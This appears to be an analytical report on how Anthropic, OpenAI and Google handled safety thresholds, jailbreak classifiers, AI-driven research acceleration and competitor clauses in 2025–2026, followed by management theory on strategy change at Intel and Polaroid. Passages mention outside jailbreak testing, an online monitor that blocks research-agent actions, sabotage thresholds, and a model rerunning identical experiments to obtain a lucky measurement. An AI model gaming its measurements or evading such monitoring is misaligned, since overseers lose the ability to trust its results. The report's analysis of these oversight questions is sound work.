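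On release day, classifiers (AI filters) screened requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. Slower classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find more. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, which are so large that stealing them would take either a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth.

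OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025, it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI classified as High in biology.

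OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company also had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but chose to take precautions anyway. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran biological tests and tried to get around the safeguards, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI gave its next main model, GPT-5, the same High rating.

Both companies responded with almost no delay because they already had a rule when they discovered the danger and didn't wait for a conclusive test.

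### What the early thresholds in biology left undone

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company released Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. Its policy at the time listed the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but left out the detailed warning tests in the original promise. A company spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had therefore prepared for the danger it faced in 2025 but had dropped a commitment that would have required it to prepare for the next level of danger.

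OpenAI's policy required security controls as well as misuse filters for a model rated High. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the company's safety claims, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had those controls in place. The review adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Safeguards can also fail after a successful launch. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk. An early threshold had determined when Anthropic should switch the classifiers on, but it did not ensure that anyone would check them every month afterwards.

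### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research guards against a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. The company wants the threshold to trigger early, before the acceleration becomes extreme.

By March 2025, the RSP had one trigger for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and another for a model that caused very rapid acceleration, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. Version 3.0 replaced the entry-level trigger with a threshold for opportunities to commit sabotage. Its threshold for automated research was a model that could replace the company's whole research staff or compress two years of AI progress into one.

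Doubling progress takes much more than doubling output. Researchers who write twice as much code still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Anthropic wanted to count only the acceleration that AI causes, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying hardware.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview crossed this threshold. Anthropic's automated research tests were no longer useful for this decision because the model beat the top human level on all of them. In one test, it made a piece of code run 399 times as fast. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that test with 40 hours of human work.

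The company relied mainly on its own experience with the model. Staff had used it heavily for weeks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. After one optimisation task, for example, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools.

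A different measurement suggested that the threshold might have been crossed. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index, then fits one straight line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company split the data. The upper end of this range is far above the threshold of two, but the estimate depended on only a few models.

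Anthropic gave four reasons why this did not amount to a doubling caused by AI:

- Interviews with the people responsible traced the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from the weaker models then available.
- The index measured the work that had gone into building Mythos Preview. The threshold concerned what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic estimated would less than double the pace of progress.
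- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out, on inspection, to be exaggerated.

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the observed fourfold gain. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 (4^0.19).

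The interviews are the most direct evidence, but the public could not check them because Anthropic kept the details confidential. The point about timing is sound, but it also means the threshold has a weakness. If a model's effect appears only in its successors, an acceleration will always show up in measured progress at least one generation late.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The tests that could have ruled out the danger no longer worked, so Anthropic had to rely on a noisy trend and the opinions of people who used the model.

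### METR's assessment

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case on automated research. It said the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about risk. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster. The company did not yet believe this research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

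From 12 August to 29 October, METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before.

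METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which gives some support to Anthropic's claim in April that the improvement up to Mythos Preview came from human research.

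In a second report published the same day, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had a partial excuse, since its report covered February to July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that two of the unreleased models METR examined finished training after that period. But METR had warned in May that Anthropic's reasoning could miss this kind of gain.

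Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

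### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the RSP, the threshold for dramatic acceleration already appeared to have been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and considers the result unsurprising.

The answer depends on what has to double. Suppose that Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The overall pace has then doubled, mostly because of AI, as Cotra's reading requires. But without the additional AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by only 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This second comparison is closer to the one Anthropic made in August. With error bars as wide as METR's, the answer is uncertain under either reading.

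Anthropic had already told investors in an amended securities filing that it might soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold. It said it had identified no current model that exceeded the threshold, and admitted that it had not always recognised significant acceleration promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In a further amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

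This was a legitimate use of the policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration. It also let Anthropic act without settling the dispute over its current models or conceding that its August report had been wrong.

### What changed in practice

When Anthropic crossed the biology threshold in 2025, it switched on a known set of protections. It had no comparable set ready for automated research, only its non-binding recommendation to make a strong argument for safety. In his February review, Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and found it especially inadequate on automated research.

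Anthropic was already changing its practice by then. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would get offices, hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic was also monitoring its research agents, about 30,000 of which worked at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that an online monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

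Anthropic described its other recent measures, including November's six-week release delay, as voluntary, so they are weak evidence of the threshold's effect. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the company's status under the RSP and the new safety steps it would take. Anthropic was also considering updating the RSP to keep humans in control of frontier development, but the policy was still at version 3.4 in early December.

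A declaration about future models may not trigger the policy's 30-day deadline for Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis, because that deadline depends on a finding about a model already in internal use.

Anthropic also had a motive to interpret its duties narrowly, because it wants its models to speed up its research, whereas it doesn't want them to help make weapons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing as making AI-driven AI research the core of its business plan, and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If the company succeeds, it will therefore face the danger that its threshold for automated research is meant to flag.

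### Observed and expected triggers

An observed trigger applies once measurements show that a model has a dangerous capability, while an expected trigger applies when the company forecasts that a model will have one. The protections for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fell between the two, because they followed inconclusive tests of existing models.

The main drawback of a trigger based on observed progress is delay. METR needed about a year of data to estimate the change in pace. If the pace doubles and a company takes a year to confirm it, its models will advance as much in that year as they previously would have in two, before work on the safeguards begins. The company then has to build the safeguards while its models keep improving at the faster pace.

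Outsiders are likely to notice even later. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting acceleration. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. In the weeks before METR reported, Anthropic's estimate had risen from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another, and METR's figure of 1.9 included newer internal models.

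A forecast can give a company time to prepare for a new capability, but it can also be a false alarm. The company then pays for safeguards it does not need, slows its research and may fall behind competitors. Repeated false alarms would also make staff less willing to take the next forecast seriously.

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost C and that missing safeguards would cause harm L. If the probability that the danger is real is p, acting early is worthwhile when the expected harm it avoids exceeds the expected waste:

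p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If the harm is nine times as great as the cost of a false alarm, a probability above 10% is enough.

In biology, the burden of precautions (C) was fairly small. Anthropic's classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power, blocked some harmless requests, and could be relaxed if Opus 4 proved less dangerous than feared. In automated research, C could include months of lost progress while competing with other companies. Much of the harm from failing to act (L) would also fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore wait for a higher probability of harm before acting than the public would want.

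Expected triggers are also harder to enforce. Outsiders can rerun a test or recalculate a trend if they have the data, but a forecast depends on plans and judgements that a company can revise. A developer could postpone an inconvenient declaration by forecasting slower progress. An expected trigger works best if the company publishes the forecast with a date and a probability, and also sets an observed trigger in case the forecast is too low.

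Forecasts of how much AI research would accelerate were too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both knew what kind of gain to look for but were surprised by how soon it came.

### How much time a threshold saves

| Case | Threshold set in advance | Safeguards worked out in advance | Response |
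|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Protections in place at release |
| Biology, OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Mostly | Safeguards activated at release, security controls unclear |
| AI research, Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | No | Threshold declared met seven months after Anthropic reported a faster trend |
| Hacking, Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | Model withheld within six weeks of internal release, still no threshold in the RSP |

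A threshold saved the most time when the company had also planned the safeguards. Anthropic had about three months between its warning with Sonnet 3.7 and the release of Opus 4 to build protections it had already described. In contrast, it spent seven months determining whether its AI research threshold applied, and still had to decide what to do next. Similarly, OpenAI had a Critical threshold for Astra but had to specify many of the development safeguards after the warning.

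Some of the seven-month delay may have been unavoidable, because Anthropic may have been right in April that humans were responsible for the faster progress. Forecasting may also not be the only reason for the success in biology, since the safeguards there were cheaper, applied mainly to customers, and did not conflict with the company's main research goal.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview shows that a company can also act quickly without a threshold. It made that decision faster than the one about the AI research threshold because its testers had thousands of real software flaws as evidence, and limiting who could buy the model was an obvious remedy. In the AI research case, its executives had only a faster trend on an index, which was less concrete, and slowing their own research was a much less attractive remedy.

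## Do gains made by a rival loosen safety rules?

A new capability at a rival company can also upset a developer's plans. The developer may release its own model sooner, with fewer checks, to avoid losing customers. Or it may take the rival's gain as a warning that its own models will soon have the same ability, and handle them more strictly. Developers reacted in both ways between 2022 and 2026.

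### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) had relayed a New York Times story that Google feared for its search business and was rushing to catch up.

Google was responding to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT more than to a capability it lacked. It had already let a small number of people use LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, according to a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said the company had held back because it faced more "reputational risk" than OpenAI, and that he realized "the window had shifted" when ChatGPT launched, as City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports.

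The best evidence of what Google changed is an internal slide presentation that the New York Times reviewed. A council of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to discuss the company's AI projects. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and a version of its search engine with chatbot features. It prioritized accuracy and safety for the search chatbot but set a lower standard for other products, where it aimed to reduce problems such as toxic content and misinformation without fully preventing them. The slides also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

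The evidence of what executives said is less direct. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, describes a recording of Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group. She told her staff that Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had instructed the council to fast-track AI projects. She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

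In the most serious allegation, two unnamed people said that in March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, and that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai acknowledged changing the document, but said she had corrected mistakes and added risks. She said reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, citing Bloomberg, adds that she acted with a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

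It is unclear who declared the "code red". The January article named Pichai, but *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that he denied doing so in a March interview. It also confirms the fast-track process.

Google loosened its product review after ChatGPT appeared. The fast track for reviews covered many products, so the change was closer to an amendment than an exception. Google had no frontier safety policy to loosen until May 2024. Some product checks remained. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT's release.

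Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, but it felt similar pressure. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long term, even though its lead is sometimes only a few weeks. If he was right, even a short safety review could let a rival win the market.

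### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote a response to careless rivals into its safety policy. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions. The company would have to:

- check carefully that the rival's release really has changed the risks;
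- acknowledge the adjustment in public;
- conclude that looser requirements would add little to the total risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause applies only if the rival releases its system. Claude Mythos Preview would not have triggered it in April 2026, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. For example, one poorly guarded model might cause 100 units of expected harm, and a second might raise the total only to 110, because most attackers need just one. Once the first model is out, the second company can truthfully say that its own adds little risk. The first company can then say the same, since withdrawing its model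 would prevent only 10 units of harm. Each company counts only 10 of the 110 units as its own, which leaves 90 that neither takes responsibility for.

The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so OpenAI cannot simply copy the rival's standard. But it also means that the least careful developer sets the minimum OpenAI must exceed. Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise of a public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained its safety changes in the summer of 2026, most of which made its rules stricter.

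### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's pledge to pause also had an exception related to competitors, which the company widened over time. GovAI traces the exception to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

| Policy | What a rival has to do | Effect on the company's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that it is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
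| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic does not commit to its industry-wide recommendations unless competitors are careful or far behind |

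Under the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was careless. It promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them in certain circumstances. Anthropic did not reduce its existing safeguards.

Anthropic listed those circumstances in an appendix, mainly for models able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument but Anthropic cannot yet match their standard. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will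 make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for the change. A rival's unexpected gain can also end a delay already under way, because the first commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

The appendix remains in version 3.4, the current policy. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. Anthropic is very unlikely to have had clear evidence that no competitor was close, since OpenAI reported the same month that its pretraining was improving much faster than before.

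### The case for dropping the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that promises to act alone made no sense while competitors were racing ahead. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 and had pushed for the change since February 2025, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. People generally understood that policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next danger level, which Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as severely.

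Karnofsky also thought the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

His third argument was about what he called a grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused alone on such evidence to look alarmist and encourage its competitors to go faster.

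GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its pledge, but became more favourable. They accepted that competition was a real obstacle, and preferred an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new public reports on risk. But they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought more public scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They added that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

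### What the critics objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's openness about the change, but considered the change a broken promise that people had relied on. He pointed out that the old exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to, while the new policy allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first. He expected other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety as a result.

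Oliver Habryka, another critic, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the policy had stated clearly when the company would pause but had not guaranteed that those conditions would never change. He said the original approach had depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now looked extremely unlikely.

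The criticism that withdrawing the pledge damages trust is stronger than the case for keeping it. Anthropic argues that developers need to act together, but competitors have less reason to rely on its next commitment if it can withdraw one when keeping it becomes harder. Anthropic deserves some credit for withdrawing early, which does less damage than withdrawing on the day a pause is due.

Mowshowitz also promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week release delay in November 2026 does not meet that condition, because it postponed a product without stopping development.

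OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that a company can pause training on its own. Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. In the following months, OpenAI halted some of its most important training for two weeks and later for 11 days, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Those pauses were short and followed security failures, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would pause for the months or years that Karnofsky thought the old RSP might require.

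### Competition or capability?

Anthropic's official explanation for version 3.0 was competition. It described a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for a careless competitor, and did not cite a particular gain that one had made.

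Capability gains explain the timing better than competition does. Competitors had been racing since before the first RSP, and the pledge barely constrained Anthropic while its models were far below the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for AI research, and the next security requirements looked impossible to meet in time. Competition then made a pause look futile as well as expensive.

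Karnofsky's account supports this reading, although he denied that high risk from current models had prompted the revision. He was worried about capabilities that Anthropic expected within two years, and had begun arguing for the change a year before staff started using Mythos Preview. The end of the pledge therefore shows a company changing its premises because of gains it foresaw, and is poor evidence of how it reacts to unexpected gains.

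GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but the clearest changes in the next few months were in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels to its policy in April, and in May OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has since promised to rewrite that framework, so it could still follow Anthropic's example.

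### When a rival's gain is a warning

The clearest case of a developer tightening its practice because of a rival came in July 2026. When OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic responded by stopping its own hacking evaluations and searching its records. The disclosure had given Anthropic a specific failure to look for, and pausing the tests disrupted its work far less than pausing development would have.

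Developers also restricted access to models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to vetted partners through Project Glasswing, and in September OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's stated reasons were its own test results, its existing threshold and the July break-in. Competition did not prevent either company from limiting access, but the two cases do not establish that one company's caution caused the other's.

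On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. It wanted organisations to fix their software before then, so it gave more defenders access to the model, while still requiring each to meet its security standards.

The forecast covers December 2026 to June 2027, but at least one competitor moved faster than forecast. By 1 September, Astra had far outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, so the outcome Anthropic feared most did not happen in that case.

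A developer that expects rivals to catch up also has less reason to hold a model back. Once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, withholding the model from the public protects few people and deprives defenders of a useful tool. In the June announcement, Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could to make Mythos-level capabilities safe for general access. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later.

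## What makes an organisation change its strategy, and how can one tell?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with accidents, a government order, fast-moving rivals and models stronger than they had planned for. Any of these could explain why a company changed its rules, so the actual cause is hard to identify. Scholars of armed forces and of business have faced the same difficulty for decades, and they disagree about whether change begins with outside pressure, senior insiders, or small decisions that leaders approve only afterwards.

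### Outside pressure or inside careers

The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared the military doctrines of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He asked whether each was offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it served political aims, and how innovative it was. Organisation theory led him to expect little innovation, because armed forces, like other large bureaucracies, protect their routines and independence. He also expected political leaders to step in when a rival became threatening, as balance of power theory predicts. On his account, doctrine changes mainly after a defeat or when civilians intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls this top-down innovation.

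Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that peacetime changes in military strategy start inside the armed forces. In his account, respected senior officers see that the conditions of war are changing and work out a new theory of how to win. They turn the theory into new tasks, then create promotion paths for officers who practise the new way of fighting. Without those paths, the people who understand the theory best never reach the ranks where they could act on it.

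Organisations change their strategy slowly. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), which discusses a 1988 essay by Rosen, stresses that disruptive thinking is only the first step, since military institutions take a generation to change. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) adds that, according to Rosen, the chaos and urgency of war favour smaller adaptations over major innovation.

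Posen and Rosen disagree most sharply about how much civilian leaders matter. According to a review on the publisher's page for Rosen's book, he found that civilian leaders have little influence on peacetime innovation, and that better intelligence about likely enemies also matters little. If he is right, a researcher should find senior insiders preparing a change in strategy years before any crisis.

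### Strategies that nobody planned

Posen and Rosen both look for somebody who wanted the change. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, allowed for strategies that nobody had intended. They placed real strategies on a scale from deliberate, where an organisation does what its leaders planned, to emergent, where many separate decisions add up to a consistent course without a plan. They identified eight types: planned, entrepreneurial, ideological, umbrella, process, unconnected, consensus and imposed. Under an umbrella strategy, for example, leaders set limits and let others choose within them, while an imposed strategy is dictated by outside forces.

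The scale describes strategies but doesn't explain why they change, though a researcher can use it to decide where to look. Mintzberg's earlier *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". For an AI developer, the relevant decisions include releases, pauses and limits on access, whether or not the safety policy mentions them.

Honda's entry into the United States shows how long a company can take to accept an emergent strategy. *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation* (Christensen and Donovan, 2008) describes how Honda sent three employees to Los Angeles to sell large road motorcycles, which leaked oil and had clutch trouble. The three had brought small Supercubs for their own transport and began riding them in the hills for fun, and other people wanted one too. The team turned down the Sears catalogue because small bikes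 were not part of the strategy, and took nearly three years to accept that the small bikes were the better business.

In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991), Stanford management professor Robert Burgelman treats a company as a population of projects that compete for resources. "Induced" projects fit the official strategy, while "autonomous" projects fall outside it and rely on spare money and staff until they can show results. If autonomous projects succeed, top managers retroactively amend the official strategy to include them, according to Mollona's restatement of the theory in *How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals?* (2017). Mollona also finds the theory vague about what top managers do before then. In his simulations, the flow of spare resources over time matters more than the stock a company starts with.

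| Explanation | What starts the change | Who acts | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posen | Defeat, or fear of a rival | Civilian leaders | A shock or an intervention before the change |
| Rosen | A new view of future conflict | Senior insiders | Long preparation and new promotion paths |
| Burgelman | Unplanned projects that win resources | Middle managers, then top managers | New practice first, new official strategy later |

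### Intel's exit from memory chips

Burgelman developed his theory mainly by studying Intel. The company's founding engineers made the first commercially successful DRAMs (dynamic random access memories), the chips that hold a computer's working data. In 1971 an Intel engineer invented the microprocessor during a project for a Japanese calculator company. Memory chips still made up most of Intel's sales through the 1970s.

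Once a month, Intel's production schedulers divided up its factory capacity. As Christensen and Donovan explain, accountants ranked the products by gross margin per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. The highest-margin product got all the capacity it needed to meet its sales forecast, then the next product got its share, and the last one got whatever remained.

Suppose the factories could process 1,000 wafers, and forecasts called for 400 wafers of microprocessors, 400 of another profitable chip and 500 of DRAMs. If DRAMs ranked last, they would get the remaining 200. If microprocessor orders then rose to 550, DRAMs would get only 50. Their output would fall by three-quarters, even though nobody had decided to leave the DRAM business.

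In the early 1980s Japanese competitors cut DRAM prices, and DRAMs sank to the bottom of Intel's ranking. Rumelt reports in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from over 80% in the 1970s to 2–3% by 1984. Even then, many top managers thought of Intel as a DRAM company, according to Stanford GSB (1996). The earliest hints that Intel should leave the DRAM business came from managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there had treated them with derision.

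Andy Grove, later Intel's chief executive, finally asked his colleague Gordon Moore what they would do if they had just bought the company. Moore said they would get out of memory. By then memory made up only 4% of sales, according to Innosight's summary of a Harvard Business Review article, but still took up a third of research spending. Christensen and Donovan put the research share at two-thirds. Even a third is about eight times memory's share of sales, so Intel's official strategy was far behind what its factories were doing.

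Intel's top management faced a choice about DRAM at the end of 1984, according to Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005). Intel left the DRAM market in 1985. It said publicly, as quoted by TrendForce, that it could not expect an "acceptable level of profitability" at prices below $3.

The internal rule does not explain everything. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) emphasises pressure from Japan and how Intel's leaders responded to it. In 1986 about 75% of the chips made in Japanese factories worked, compared with about 60% of similar chips made in American factories. After the crisis of 1985, Intel's upper management ordered a fundamental reform of production, and Lécuyer thinks the company could not have recovered without it. Also in 1985, Moore and Grove decided to stop licensing other firms to make Intel's newest microprocessor, which gave Intel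 control of the price.

Intel may also have been lucky. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* quotes Burgelman's own observation that Intel could at first convert its factories fairly easily from DRAMs to other chips. If the factories had been specialised, the same ranking would have left expensive equipment idle, and managers would probably have resisted it.

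Intel changed course much faster in 1994, when customers protested about a flaw in its Pentium chip. Within several weeks it agreed to exchange every flawed chip. The exchange was a far smaller step than giving up its founding business, so the contrast proves little about speed in general, but it fits Posen's view that an outside shock can overcome resistance quickly.

### Polaroid's unused skill

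Polaroid deliberately developed digital imaging but failed to build a business on it. The company led the market for instant photography, and its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid*, date the company's digital imaging group to 1981. By 1989 digital imaging took more than 40% of research spending and had produced major technical breakthroughs.

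Polaroid had a prototype digital camera in 1992 but announced the product only in March 1996, partly because management delayed it, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*. In 1997 established products still brought in over 90% of revenue, and digital imaging had lost $120–130 million.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) traces Polaroid's failure partly to its managers' beliefs. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film, as razor companies do on blades. Tripsas told UC Santa Barbara that the managers were stuck on the belief that this was the only way to make money. A digital camera needs no film, so it seemed unprofitable to them.

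The managers' belief explains the delay better than it explains Polaroid's eventual failure. The camera cost about $3,000 to $5,000, so an earlier launch would have reached mainly professionals. The managers may have been right that cameras alone would earn little, but they were wrong to assume that customers would keep buying film.

Research spending was a poor guide to strategy at Intel and Polaroid. Intel spent heavily on research into a product it had almost stopped making, and Polaroid spent heavily on research into products it hardly sold. A large budget for safety research is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer has changed its strategy. How the company trains and releases its models is better evidence.

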